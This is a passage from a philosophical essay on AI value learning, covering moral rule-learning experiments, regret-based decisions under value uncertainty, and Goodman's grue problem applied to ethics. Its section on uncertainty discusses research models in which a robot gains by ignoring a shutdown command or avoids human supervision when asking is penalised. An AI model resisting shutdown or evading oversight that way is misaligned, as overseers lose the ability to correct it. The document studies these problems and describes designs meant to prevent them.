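The probability that the next rule is consequence-based is 2/3 after one consequence-based rule, 4/5 after three, and 1/5 after three act-based rules. But everyone in the experiments had learned rules before. If an adult had already learned 100 act-based rules, three consequence-based ones would raise the probability only from about 1 per cent to 4 per cent, which an experiment could easily miss. Perhaps participants treated the rules in the experiment as a separate system, as a visitor to a foreign country might.

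The results show that evidence can change the expectation, but not that evidence created it. People might have an innate preference for act-based rules that experience can adjust. Ayars and Nichols claim only that the bias might be learned.

### What no rule mentions

No matter how many rules Anna has learned, they don't cover most of what she could do tomorrow. A closure principle settles every case the rules leave open. The principle of liberty permits anything not expressly forbidden, while the principle of residual prohibition forbids anything not expressly permitted. Nichols's book *Rational Rules* tries to explain how people come to believe a principle of liberty.

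Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, found that people can learn either a principle of liberty, under which anything not forbidden is allowed, or one of residual prohibition, under which anything not allowed is forbidden. People who learned prohibitions tended to infer liberty, and those who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition, although in two of the experiments the permission group's answers were no different from chance. People who learned both kinds of rule leaned somewhat towards liberty.

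*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer result from a similar story. In the story, a farm's rule book for mice has just two rules, about the red barn and the yellow barn. Participants were asked whether a mouse may visit the green barn. Adults answered on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible), and children aged four to six said whether it was okay.

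| The two rules | Adults' average rating | Children who said it was okay |
|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed in these barns | 1.93 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit these barns | 5.74 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must visit these barns | 4.02 | 10 of 33 |

The first two rows make sense if people assume that the rule book's author was trying to be helpful. Suppose an author listing prohibitions would mention a ban on the green barn nine times in ten. If the book doesn't mention one, the odds that the barn is open rise tenfold. An author listing permissions would have mentioned the green barn if it were open, so its absence from the list is evidence that it is closed.

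A value learner can make the same inference. If Anna tells a house-sitter not to use the bicycle or the radio, the house-sitter can reasonably use the kettle. If she says that the house-sitter may use the bicycle and the radio, the house-sitter probably shouldn't borrow her car. A learner that always assumed unmentioned actions were allowed would wrongly conclude that borrowing the car was fine.

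Gaus and Nichols also argue that societies should adopt the principle of liberty, because it lets people explore new circumstances that no rule covers. This may be a good reason to want Anna to hold the principle, but it isn't evidence that she does.

### An innate moral grammar

The philosopher and legal scholar John Mikhail thinks that much of this structure is innate. Noam Chomsky argued that children get too little evidence to learn all of grammar from it, and Mikhail argues the same about morality. Even three- and four-year-olds have a fairly subtle grasp of moral rules, and people draw distinctions that hardly anyone teaches, such as the one between intended and foreseen harm. Mikhail's moral grammar also has closure principles.

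The assumptions people make when they learn norms may also include a presumption of innocence. When somebody does something unfamiliar that has both a good and a bad effect, an observer has to guess which one the person intended. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) propose that people make this guess using a "good intention prior", and report studies of adults and preschoolers that support it. For example, if Anna set off a fire alarm that warned people but made her classmate cry, an observer with this prior would assume she meant to warn people.

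Nichols answers that children have more evidence than Mikhail allows, because they can also draw inferences from the examples adults choose. Experiments on adults can't easily settle the dispute. For instance, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes studies in which people made fewer mistakes when looking for violations of a minimum drinking age than of an abstract rule about numbers and colours. An innate ability to spot cheats would explain this, but so would a lifetime of practice with social rules.

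It matters to an observer whether these assumptions are innate or learned, because innate assumptions would be much the same for everyone. If people learn them, the observer has to find out what Anna's upbringing taught her to expect.

### Learning how much other people count

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues combine the two views. They treat part of a person's morality as a set of weights on other people's welfare. They suggest that giving others some weight is part of a universal human core, but that people learn how much weight to give each person. For example, some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption, while others regard it as an obligation.

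In a simplified version, Anna values an outcome at

her own welfare + w₁ × her relatives' welfare + w₂ × strangers' welfare

If Anna gives up 3 points of welfare so that her brother gains 5, w₁ must be at least 0.6. If she refuses to give up 3 so that a stranger gains 10, w₂ is at most 0.3. We can predict that she would give up 3 points for a cousin who gains 6, even if we have never seen her with a cousin. The full model is recursive, so when Anna counts her brother's welfare, she also counts how much he cares about his children.

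Real choices are noisier than this, and the learner may see only a few. The model therefore uses hierarchical Bayesian inference, which jointly estimates Anna's weights and the principles behind many people's weights. If nearly everyone in her town favours relatives, the learner can make a reasonable guess about Anna from one ambiguous choice. The overhypotheses of Ayars and Nichols similarly let a learner infer a rule from little evidence.

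Learners also have to decide which values to adopt. In external alignment, they move towards the values of people they care about. External alignment alone would only average existing opinions over generations, so it can't explain new moral ideas. In internal alignment, learners adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. If Anna gives foreigners a weight of 0.1 and then becomes close friends with one, she may raise the weight for all foreigners.

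The paper explores the model mainly through simulations, so it shows more about how people could learn such weights than about how they do. The weights also concern how well people fare, so they can't by themselves explain why Anna might think killing is worse than letting die. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept that the weights cover just one aspect of morality, but this limit means that two leading accounts of moral learning give an observer hypotheses of quite different forms.

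### What if everyone did that?

People can also judge cases for which nobody has taught them a rule. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) study one way people do this, by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to act the same way. Asking instead what would happen if everyone actually did so would make it wrong to become a dentist, since nobody would be left to do other jobs.

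In their main example, 20 people are fishing in a lake on holiday when a powerful new hook goes on sale. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others aren't interested. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided against it to protect the fish.

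John's hook does no harm in either version, but 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable when nobody else was interested in using one, and only 44 per cent when everyone was. In another experiment, all the holidaymakers were interested but chose to stick to traditional methods. 51 per cent of participants approved of John using the hook if too many hooks would destroy the fish, and 93 per cent if the fish were safe however many people used them. So participants weren't just copying the other holidaymakers' opinions.

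The model for these judgements is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(m)) + b))

where U(n) is the total welfare if n people use the hook, m is the number who would like to, τ measures how much welfare affects the judgement, and b is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. It has the same shape as the formula for training reward models, but it compares two situations that will never happen.

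This is awkward for Vassend's causal condition. The others' unfulfilled wish to use the hook changes nothing that John's fishing affects, but it changes what people think of his fishing. A defender could say that the condition is about how good outcomes are, not what is permissible. That seems fair, but a value learner needs to know about the wish to predict whether Anna would disapprove of John.

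Many people do not universalize, though. Levine and colleagues asked each participant about six different numbers of interested people. Of the participants, 55 per cent always approved of John, 18 per cent never did, and only 27 per cent changed their answer with the number. Those who changed their answer mostly did so where the model predicts, near the point at which the fish would die out. The researchers had excluded half of the original 700 participants for failing questions about the story.

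Children aged 4 to 11 heard two versions of a story about a boy who wants to take one stone from a path for his collection. In one version, other children also wanted a stone, and in the other, none did. Of the 180 children who judged both versions, 26 approved only when no other child wanted a stone, 11 approved only when others did, and the remaining 143 gave the same answer twice. The difference between 26 and 11 is unlikely to be due to chance, but a learner that assumed every child reasons like the 26 would be wrong about most of them.

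Universalization has an underdetermination problem of its own. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule could be that everyone may use it, that everyone may use it on 17 July, or that everyone called John may use it. The last rule would not harm the fish population. People obviously don't consider it, but the formula doesn't explain why.

### Expectations that depend on upbringing

If people learn their expectations, they can learn different ones. Somebody who grew up under laws that punish accidents may read a new rule differently than Anna does. Stegall and colleagues suggest that their results may be specific to Western cultures, where adults put a high value on choice. In societies with stricter norms, adults who learn that mice must visit two barns might infer, as the children did, that the other barns are closed.

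People can also hold several sets of expectations at once. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* reports that by middle childhood, children quickly worked out how kind or unkind people were in a new setting and expected the same of behaviour they hadn't observed. They adjusted their own behaviour to match, but only in that setting. An observer who learned Anna's assumptions at her office might therefore be wrong about the ones she makes with her family.

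The approach can still be useful, because the observer can estimate a community's expectations from its existing rules, as the participants in the experiments did. But the assumptions then vary by community, so somebody has to decide whose to use.

### Learning a norm well does not make it right

A rational learner can acquire terrible norms. Partington and colleagues mention an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. A child who hears adults condemn only thefts within the group and applies the size principle correctly should reach the same conclusion. Likewise, a child in a country where only men vote should conclude that only men may vote.

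May objects to Nichols that the learner's evidence is mostly what parents and society call a violation, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. May also doubts that such learning explains some of the most important moral changes. For example, many Americans across age groups and religious denominations came to accept gay people within a few decades. May thinks a major reason was that people discovered that friends and relatives they already loved were gay, and then couldn't justify rejecting others. That process is closer to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' internal alignment than to counting examples.

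Nichols defends act-based rules as easy to follow and enforce. That may well be true, and it is a reason to use the rules, but it doesn't show that letting somebody drown is less bad than drowning them. As with Anna's excuses for people who broke promises to companies, this objection matters less to an observer who only wants to know what she thinks.

### Rules with no evident purpose

Even that observer has to be careful, because people can enforce a norm without valuing what it seems to protect. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) distinguish important rules, such as speed limits, from what they call silly rules, such as dress codes. Other people benefit directly when someone obeys an important rule, but nobody does when someone obeys a silly one, although breaking it may cause great offence.

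Their example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. The feathers and the smoking have religious meaning, and leaving them out breaks a moral rule. One man who used bright feathers and made his arrows much longer than everyone else's was mocked, and didn't socialise with the rest of the village. On nine hunting trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, shooting most of the game with a shotgun. An AI system that inferred the purpose of an arrow from its use would probably leave out the smoking and make far fewer arrows.

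Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that such rules help a group even if each one is useless. People want to know whether their neighbours will help punish serious violations, and they can find out by watching how the neighbours react to trivial ones. Suppose 60 per cent of a group would punish violations, and belonging to the group is worthwhile if more than half would. After five encounters involving important rules, a member's estimate has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so the member can't tell whether to stay. If nine in ten rules are silly, the member sees about 50 encounters in the same time, and the standard error is only 7 points.

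They simulated groups of 100 agents that had suddenly become unsure how many others would punish. When silly rules were easy to enforce and made up 90 per cent of the rules, about three-quarters of the groups survived, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40 per cent of agents would actually punish, so that the group was no longer worth belonging to, groups with many silly rules broke up faster. When silly rules were hard to enforce, they did more harm than good. The simulations show that useless rules could persist for good reasons, but they don't establish that the Awá smoke their feathers for such reasons.

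Silly rules give one reason to use human learners' assumptions. A child can learn which feathers are allowed without knowing what the rule is for, while an observer who expects every rule to have a practical purpose may dismiss it as a mistake. But the size principle and overhypotheses are about what a rule forbids, not how much people would mind if it changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system that doesn't distinguish silly rules from important ones will expect speed limits to vary between societies as freely as dress codes do. It will also treat all the rules it sees people enforce as equally important, which works well until following them all becomes too difficult. An observer could then learn a lot from which rules people give up first.

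## Keeping several value hypotheses open

Each assumption discussed so far can make an observer confidently wrong about what someone values. Perhaps the observer should adopt none of these assumptions, keep every value hypothesis that fits the evidence, choose actions that turn out tolerably under all the remaining hypotheses, and look for more evidence. This can work well when there are few hypotheses, but someone has to decide which ones to consider.

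### Booking a ticket without knowing why Anna takes the bus

Suppose a helper is booking Anna's trip to her sister. Besides the flight and the train, the helper can now book a night coach, which is fairly cheap and pollutes fairly little. Two hypotheses fit everything Anna has done so far: that she values saving money (H1) and that she values limiting environmental damage (H2).

| | Value under H1 | Value under H2 | Largest regret |
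|---|---|---|---|
| A: flight | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| B: train | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| C: night coach | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If H1 has probability p, the expected value is 20p − 10 for the flight, 10 − 20p for the train, and 4 for the coach. The coach is therefore best whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. Two observers who put p at 0.35 and 0.65 disagree about Anna's values, but both would book the coach.

The helper can also choose without assigning probabilities to the hypotheses. The regret of an action is the value it loses compared with the best action available under the true hypothesis. The best ticket is worth 10 under either hypothesis, so the coach has a regret of 6 whichever is true, while the flight and the train each have a regret of 20 if the helper guesses wrong. Under the minimax regret rule, the helper picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the coach.

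A third hypothesis, H3, is that Anna is equally happy to fly or take the train but would find a night on a coach unbearable. Under H3, the coach is worth −100 and the other two are worth 0. H3 also fits the evidence of her bus, her coat and her library book. The coach's largest regret is now 100, so it is no longer the choice that minimises maximum regret. If H1 and H2 are equally probable, an observer who maximises expected value would still book the coach as long as H3 had a probability below about 4 per cent. Minimax regret doesn't take probability into account, so it rules out the coach even if the probability of H3 is one in a million.

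The list of hypotheses therefore functions as a prior. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes more generally that decision makers have to specify the set of possible states before they can apply such a rule. If the helper leaves out H3 because hardly anyone hates coaches that much, it is judging how probable H3 is.

The rule also compares losses across hypotheses. Multiplying every value under H2 by ten would not change how Anna behaves if H2 is true. But with only H1 and H2 on the list, it would raise the coach's largest regret to 60 and the flight's to 200 while leaving the train's at 20, so the helper would book the train. Theorists often avoid this problem by putting all reward functions on the same scale, which is another assumption that Anna's choices can't test.

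### Asking only what the decision needs

The helper can choose questions by how much they reduce regret. Regan (2012) used this method in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, starting with partial information about a reward function, and produced nearly optimal policies without anyone specifying the whole function.

When the helper is considering all three hypotheses, a good question to ask Anna is whether she minds flying. If she does, H2 is true and the helper books the train. If she doesn't, H1 or H3 is true, and no ticket is better than the flight under either. Her answer reduces the largest regret to zero, and the helper doesn't need to know how she feels about coaches.

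The helper still hasn't learned what Anna values, though. A limit on regret for one set of options does not generally carry over to another (*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 2026). Suppose Anna doesn't mind flying, but there are no flights for her next trip. Choosing the coach could now lose 100 and choosing the train could lose 14, because the helper can't tell H1 from H3.

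### When every reward function is on the list

Admitting every possible reward function avoids leaving out the true one, but caution then helps very little. Suppose ten letters arrive from Anna's bank. One hypothesis gives 1 point for each letter the helper opens, and its mirror image gives 1 point for each letter left closed. If the helper opens k letters, the regret is 10 − k under the first hypothesis and k under the second. The safest policy is to open five, which has a regret of 5 under both hypotheses, half of the worst possible regret.

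*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that an agent can be unable to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. The agent sees a possibly false version of its reward, for example because a sensor is broken. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any true reward function and any pattern of corruption are possible. For every true reward function R, the opposite function 1 − R, with a matching pattern of corruption, would make the agent see exactly the same thing, so the agent behaves the same way in both cases.

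Suppose it earns G under R over t steps. Under the mirror image it earns t − G. Let M be the most that any policy could earn under R and m the least. The best possible total under the mirror image is then t − m, so the two regrets add up to

(M − G) + [(t − m) − (t − G)] = M − m

At least one of them must be half of M − m or more. In the environment where M − m is largest, every policy therefore risks at least half the maximum possible regret.

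Armstrong and Mindermann use this theorem to argue that there is no safe way to help Anna without assumptions about her rationality. They treat her behaviour as the corrupted signal and her unknown planner as the source of the corruption. Under the theorem, some policies are still better than others, since opening five letters risks less than opening all ten. But nobody would call opening five letters good help. To do better, the helper has to rule out some of the mirror images, which takes a normative assumption, though perhaps only a short one.

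Everitt and colleagues also show that assuming a limit on the number of false reports can let an agent learn the true reward function. If at most q places give false reports, and more than 2q places report on the reward for every state, the majority is always right and the agent's average regret falls to zero. For example, if at most two of Anna's friends are wrong about what she wants, the helper can ask five of them and trust the majority. The majority will be wrong if most of them share a misconception. Everitt and colleagues suggest that corruption caused by human irrationality probably needs different assumptions from corruption caused by faulty sensors.

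Limiting the number of false reports isn't enough if the agent can learn about each state only by visiting it. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with ten risky states in which an agent that correctly applies Bayes' rule can still lose 0.9 points per step, out of a possible 1.

### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

A more hopeful argument is that uncertainty gives an AI system a reason to let people overrule it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a game in which a robot learns about a person's utility from her choices. The robot can then carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to her, letting her approve or stop the plan.

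In a simplified version, a ticket is worth 10 to Anna with probability p and −10 otherwise, and not booking is worth 0. If the robot books without asking, the expected value is 20p − 10. If Anna always judges correctly, asking her is worth 10p, which is better than booking unless p is 1. If she makes a mistake one time in ten, asking is worth 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, which is better than booking only when p is below 0.9. The robot therefore stops asking once it is more confident that the ticket is good for Anna than that she would judge correctly.

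Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty never gains from deferring to a person who makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that used only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. So a structural assumption can be dangerous simply by making the observer too confident. If a simplicity prior led the robot to assign one hypothesis a probability of 0.99, it would book Anna's ticket without asking.

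But the robot in this model has a Gaussian process prior, whose settings both players know. The prior assumes that Anna's values are smooth, so the robot is uncertain only within that assumption. The guarantee doesn't cover a robot whose prior excludes her true values.

### Letting people say they can't compare

Benavoli and colleagues next argue that systems should allow for incomplete preferences. A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. For example, the flight may score 10 for money and 0 for the environment, and the train the reverse. Anna may have no settled way to trade money off against the environment.

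If we force her to choose, she has to give money some weight on the spot, and that weight may change from day to day. If the weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.65, she will choose the flight 60 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a single utility function will conclude that she slightly prefers flying and often makes mistakes. But she isn't making mistakes, and if one ticket were better in both respects, she would choose it every time.

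This matters for safety because a robot that thinks Anna makes mistakes has less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and learning several utility functions instead of one. They prove that this restores the earlier results about deferring. They also criticise the usual practice of making annotators always pick a winner when collecting data for reward models.

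That criticism seems right, but a robot that acts only when one option is better on every count will often do nothing. As *The Specification Trap* argues, it can choose between the flight and the train only by using some hidden weighting, breaking the tie arbitrarily or asking a person, and asking about every decision doesn't scale.

### One rule that nothing can outweigh

Utilities are Archimedean if enough of a small good always outweighs a large one. Benavoli and colleagues argue that Archimedean utilities make it hard to build a robot that is useful but also shuts down when told to. If obeying a shutdown command is worth 100 points and each finished task is worth 1, a robot with 101 tasks left scores higher by ignoring the command. If obeying is worth infinitely many points, every obedient plan has the same infinite score and the robot can't choose the best one. They therefore give the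 shutdown command lexical priority, so that task value matters only between equally obedient plans.

They admit that this is harder to do for other rules. A robot that gave "do not kill" absolute priority might refuse even to drive to a café, because of the slight risk to life. A shutdown command is clearer, and people can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot.

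Benavoli and colleagues doubt that a robot could reliably learn this priority from people's choices, and think it more sensible to build it in. Designers would then be making a very strong structural assumption. This may be a good idea, because we can want a robot to obey a shutdown command whatever Anna turns out to value. But it means that their proposal settles one question about values in advance in order to keep most of the others open.

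### Refining values before acting

Anna may not know exactly what she values either. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that she should expect to gain from working it out before she acts. In their model, she divides an option into more specific versions and considers how much she values each.

Suppose she values visiting her sister at 6. She hasn't thought about whether to stay for a weekend or a week, but she expects one to be worth 9 and the other 3, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If she picks without thinking about it, her expected value is 6, whereas thinking about it first lets her choose the one worth 9.

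In general, let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will give to the two versions after reflection, and q the probability of the first version given that she takes the option. The theorem assumes that her present valuation is the average she expects after reflection:

U(option) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

The larger of two different numbers is greater than a weighted average of them. So if u₁ and u₂ might differ, she expects to do better by learning their values and choosing the better version.

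The theorem applies to an option that is currently among her best, provided that reflection involves no loss and she doesn't already expect to value the option more or less after thinking about it. Somebody who knows that she talks herself out of every holiday doesn't meet the last condition. If each round of reflection does involve a loss and the gains shrink, London and Mohseni show that she should stop when the next expected gain is smaller than the loss. With gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 and a loss of 1 per round, she should think twice and stop, for a net gain of 2.5.

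Reflection can also remove a dilemma. Anna may be torn between a cheap flight and a clean train until she distinguishes an ordinary train ticket from one booked months ahead for €35. The advance ticket is both cheaper and cleaner than the flight, so she no longer has to decide how much each value matters. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has a positive probability, though possibly a very small one, of removing the dilemma this way if she gives some probability to a suitable range of outcomes.

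This is a good argument for giving people time to think before we record their preferences. It is less useful to an observer choosing between H1 and H2, because the theorem is about dividing up options and doesn't show which hypothesis about Anna is true. A helper who discovers the advance ticket can offer it to her, but a helper who realises that visits can be long or short still has to find out which she would prefer.

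### Whether a utility function belongs on the list

All the hypotheses about Anna's trip assign numbers to tickets. *The Specification Trap* also objects to this, claiming that treating human values as a utility function is already a normative commitment presented as a modelling choice.

The claim is part of a larger argument against fixed representations of values, based on three problems. First, facts about what people choose don't establish what anyone ought to do. Second, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, the paper holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there is no correct set of weights for a system to discover. Third, a capable AI system changes the world in ways that make old descriptions of values inadequate. For instance, designers may train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains itself clearly. If it later learns to give clear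 explanations that don't match how it reached its answers, "transparent" covers both clarity and accuracy, which nobody had needed to distinguish before.

The paper's main point is that the usual solutions undermine each other. Designers could collect more data about behaviour, but if values conflict, the data will reflect the conflict. They could keep several objectives, but what those objectives mean may change. The problem becomes inescapable when a representation of values stops changing in response to the process it governs. Regular retraining helps, but on this view it only replaces one fixed target with a newer one.

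This is a problem for a helper with a fixed list of hypotheses, because the helper can never conclude that all of them are wrong. Adding a hypothesis called "something else" helps only if the helper can say how probable Anna's choices would be if that hypothesis were true.

But the claim that a utility function is a normative commitment seems too broad. An economist who uses one to predict Anna's shopping is making a claim about her behaviour, which a cycle in her purchases could refute. The commitment becomes normative when a helper uses the function to decide what should happen to her, especially if she says that two options can't be compared and the helper ranks them anyway. The paper also relies heavily on Berlin's view, which is controversial.

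As an alternative to fixed specifications, the paper proposes a system whose values keep developing through its interactions with people. It leaves open whether anyone can build one, and accepts fixed specifications for limited tools under outside supervision. Such a system would also have to act by deadlines, such as booking a ticket before a train leaves, and its designers would have to decide which changes in its values count as improvements.

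### What caution costs

Doing nothing also has consequences. Suppose missing the visit is worth −8 to Anna under each of the three hypotheses. Staying at home then has a largest regret of 18, compared with 20 for the flight or the train and 100 for the coach, so a helper who applies minimax regret to these four options will leave her at home. Yet tossing a coin between the flight and the train has an expected value of 0 under every hypothesis, which is better than −8. The helper would choose the coin toss if it were on the list, so the choice depends on which options the designer includes as well as on the hypotheses.

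Questions take up people's time, but a cautious learner that asks fewer of them still needs some form of the smoothness assumption. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the agent can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided every catastrophe. The agent can manage with few questions if what it learns in one case also applies to similar cases and it knows what kinds of policy the mentor might follow.

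Benavoli and colleagues find that if asking carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will avoid supervision even when the person never makes mistakes. They recommend that people who want to stay in charge shouldn't penalise the robot for asking. But answering takes the person's time and attention. If the robot ignores this, Anna could spend her evenings answering questions about her post, and she might start approving everything without reading it.

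She might also not answer at all, since someone who ignores letters from her bank may also ignore a message asking whether to open them. If the helper leaves the letters closed until she replies, it will preserve the mistake it was meant to correct. If it opens them after a week without a reply, its designer has decided what her silence means.

Many decisions also affect more than one person. Benavoli and colleagues model a single human and leave larger groups for later work. If Anna wants to stay for a week and her sister prefers a weekend, a helper that defers to people still has to decide which of them to ask.

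## How the choice of description decides what counts as simple, similar or separate

A helper that keeps several hypotheses about Anna open has to express them in some vocabulary, and so does an observer who prefers hypotheses that are simple, smooth or divide value into parts. How short a hypothesis is depends on the language it is written in, how close two cases are depends on the measure of distance, and how value divides into parts depends on the chosen variables. Two observers can therefore agree on the data and the structural assumption but disagree about Anna because they describe the world differently.

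Which incomes count as similar can depend on the scale, even when both scales are ordinary ones. Suppose an observer knows how much Anna would value a monthly income of €1,000 and wants to predict how much she would value €2,000. In euros, €1,000 and €2,000 are as close together as €101,000 and €102,000. In doublings, the first pair is one doubling apart and the second about a seventieth of a doubling. An observer who assumes smoothness will make quite different predictions on the two scales.

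Locality also depends on the description, as the example of the two islanders shows. The mild egalitarian view of their situation can't be divided into a part for each person, but it is a sum of two terms if we describe the situation by total welfare and the gap between the islanders. The square-root rule can be divided by person but not by total and gap. Vassend uses causes to determine which variables can interact, but someone still has to choose the variables in the causal graph.

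### Grue and a moral counterpart

Nelson Goodman gave an extreme example of this problem. An object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2036, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that an emerald dug up in 2037 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

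Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. He added the word "bleen", for objects that are blue if first observed before 2036 and green otherwise. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if first observed before 2036, and bleen otherwise".

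We can do the same with "cruel" and "kind". An act is "crind" if it is cruel and happens before 2036, or kind and happens later. An act is "kuel" if it is kind and happens before 2036, or cruel and happens later.

| | In English | In the language of crind and kuel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Cruel acts are wrong | Crind acts before 2036 and kuel acts after that are wrong |
| Rival rule | Cruel acts before 2036 and kind acts after that are wrong | Crind acts are wrong |

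Both rules fit every judgement anyone has made about a past act. If the longer wording takes 30 extra bits, a simplicity prior written in English favours the ordinary rule by about a billion to one, and a prior written in the other language favours the rival by as much. Changing languages adds only a limited number of bits to a rule's length, but here those bits account for the whole difference between the rules. Assuming smoothness doesn't help either. Tormenting a cat in 2035 and feeding one in 2037 are both crind, so an observer who measures distance in that language will expect them to be about equally bad.

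One reply is that we can see an act is cruel without knowing the date, while we need a calendar to know whether it is crind. This separates the two words, but we also need a calendar to know whether a library book is overdue, and that can matter morally. We could allow dates only where a promise or a rule has set one, but then we are relying on a view about what matters.

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, which means preferring words that people have already used successfully to make predictions. This rules out "grue" and "crind", which nobody has used that way. But "illegitimate" passes the test, because people applied it to children for centuries and used it to predict how others would treat them. Entrenchment is therefore a reasonable guide to what people have valued, but a much worse guide to what they should value.

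Nobody will build a value learner that uses the concept "crind", but ordinary concepts can diverge in the same way. "Cruel" and "cruel to a living thing" may have applied to the same acts so far, but if somebody built a machine that could suffer, only "cruel" could apply to mistreating it. Both concepts are reasonable, and it isn't obvious which is simpler.

### Natural properties

David Lewis met this problem in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), which proposes that the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever true system best combines simplicity with information. But any system can be made trivially simple. Let F be a predicate that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the system is true. The whole system can then be stated as one short axiom, "everything is F". A language that uses the single symbol 0 for the reasonable account of Anna makes that account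 simple in the same way.

Lewis's remedy is to restrict the basic vocabulary to words for perfectly natural properties. He needs this restriction because he also counts every class of things as a property, however mixed its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes him as saying that properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well".

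To judge some acts more similar than others, an observer has to count some properties and ignore the rest. Ten acts, for example, can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different classes, and any two of the acts belong together to exactly 2⁸ = 256 of them. If every class counts as a property, two thefts have no more in common than a theft and a birthday party.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains that naturalness comes in degrees, with the perfectly natural properties at the top. Lewis also used naturalness in his theory of meaning. What people mean by a word depends partly on how they use it, but more natural properties are also more eligible to be meant. Our use of "cruel" so far fits both cruel acts and crind ones, but we mean cruelty if it is the more natural property.

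Some moral realists have extended this to "wrong", in response to a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "wrong" to criticise and discourage acts, just as we do, but they apply it to somewhat different acts. Suppose our use mostly depends on how much harm an act does, and theirs on whether it breaks a duty. Most of us would think we disagree with them about what is wrong. But if use alone fixed the meaning, we would be talking about different things. Realists can reply that one moral property is much more eligible than its neighbours, so both communities mean that property, and at least one is often mistaken about it. If so, a moral theory that picks out a natural property would be more likely to be true, and simplicity would count as some evidence for a moral theory.

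Moral properties, however, may not be natural in Lewis's sense. The usual candidates for perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as charge. We could rank other properties by the length of their definitions in those terms. This would rank crind below cruelty, because defining crind seems to require defining cruelty and kindness as well as specifying a date. But it would also wrongly favour "makes pain nerves fire" over cruelty. That property has a far shorter physical definition, although it covers dentistry and leaves out humiliation. If cruelty takes a million bits to define and the nerve property takes 200,000, cruelty would have to fit the evidence better by 800,000 bits before a learner preferred it. By comparison, Anna's three exceptions for companies improved the fit by at most about 13 bits.

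A moral realist could insist that wrongness is itself a basic feature of the world, as natural as electric charge. The argument then works, but only for people who already believe something very close to its conclusion.

### Using the description people use

Lewis may have used the idea of naturalness for two different purposes. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* distinguishes the properties on which all other truths depend from those it is rational to use in predictions, such as green rather than grue. A property could be good for predictions without being close to fundamental.

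Pruss (2021) makes a similar distinction between properties that are natural in themselves and those that are natural for us. Greenness is physically messy, but we can observe it directly, and it is more natural for us than some properties that are physically much neater. Pruss finds it deeply puzzling why we should trust predictions based on properties that are natural only for us. His short answer is that trusting them is in our nature, and our nature sets the standards for what we ought to believe. Gómez Sánchez also expects the authority of naturalness to depend partly on facts about us, such as our goals and limitations, and isn't convinced that this weakens that authority.

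The puzzle is less serious for Anna's values than for emeralds. It is a little surprising that our concepts predict the colour of emeralds well, since the colour doesn't depend on those concepts, but Anna's values do depend on hers. She learned what to condemn partly by learning words like "cruel", and she could hardly care about crind acts when nobody has taught her the concept. So we should expect her values to be fairly simple and smooth when described in her own terms. I think this is the best reason for choosing the human description, though it supports only predictions about what she values.

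### Testing human similarity judgments

If this is right, a learner whose measure of similarity matches people's should learn their values faster. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a coin from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. They asked 200 people how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, such as morality or fairness, with 20 people per quality.

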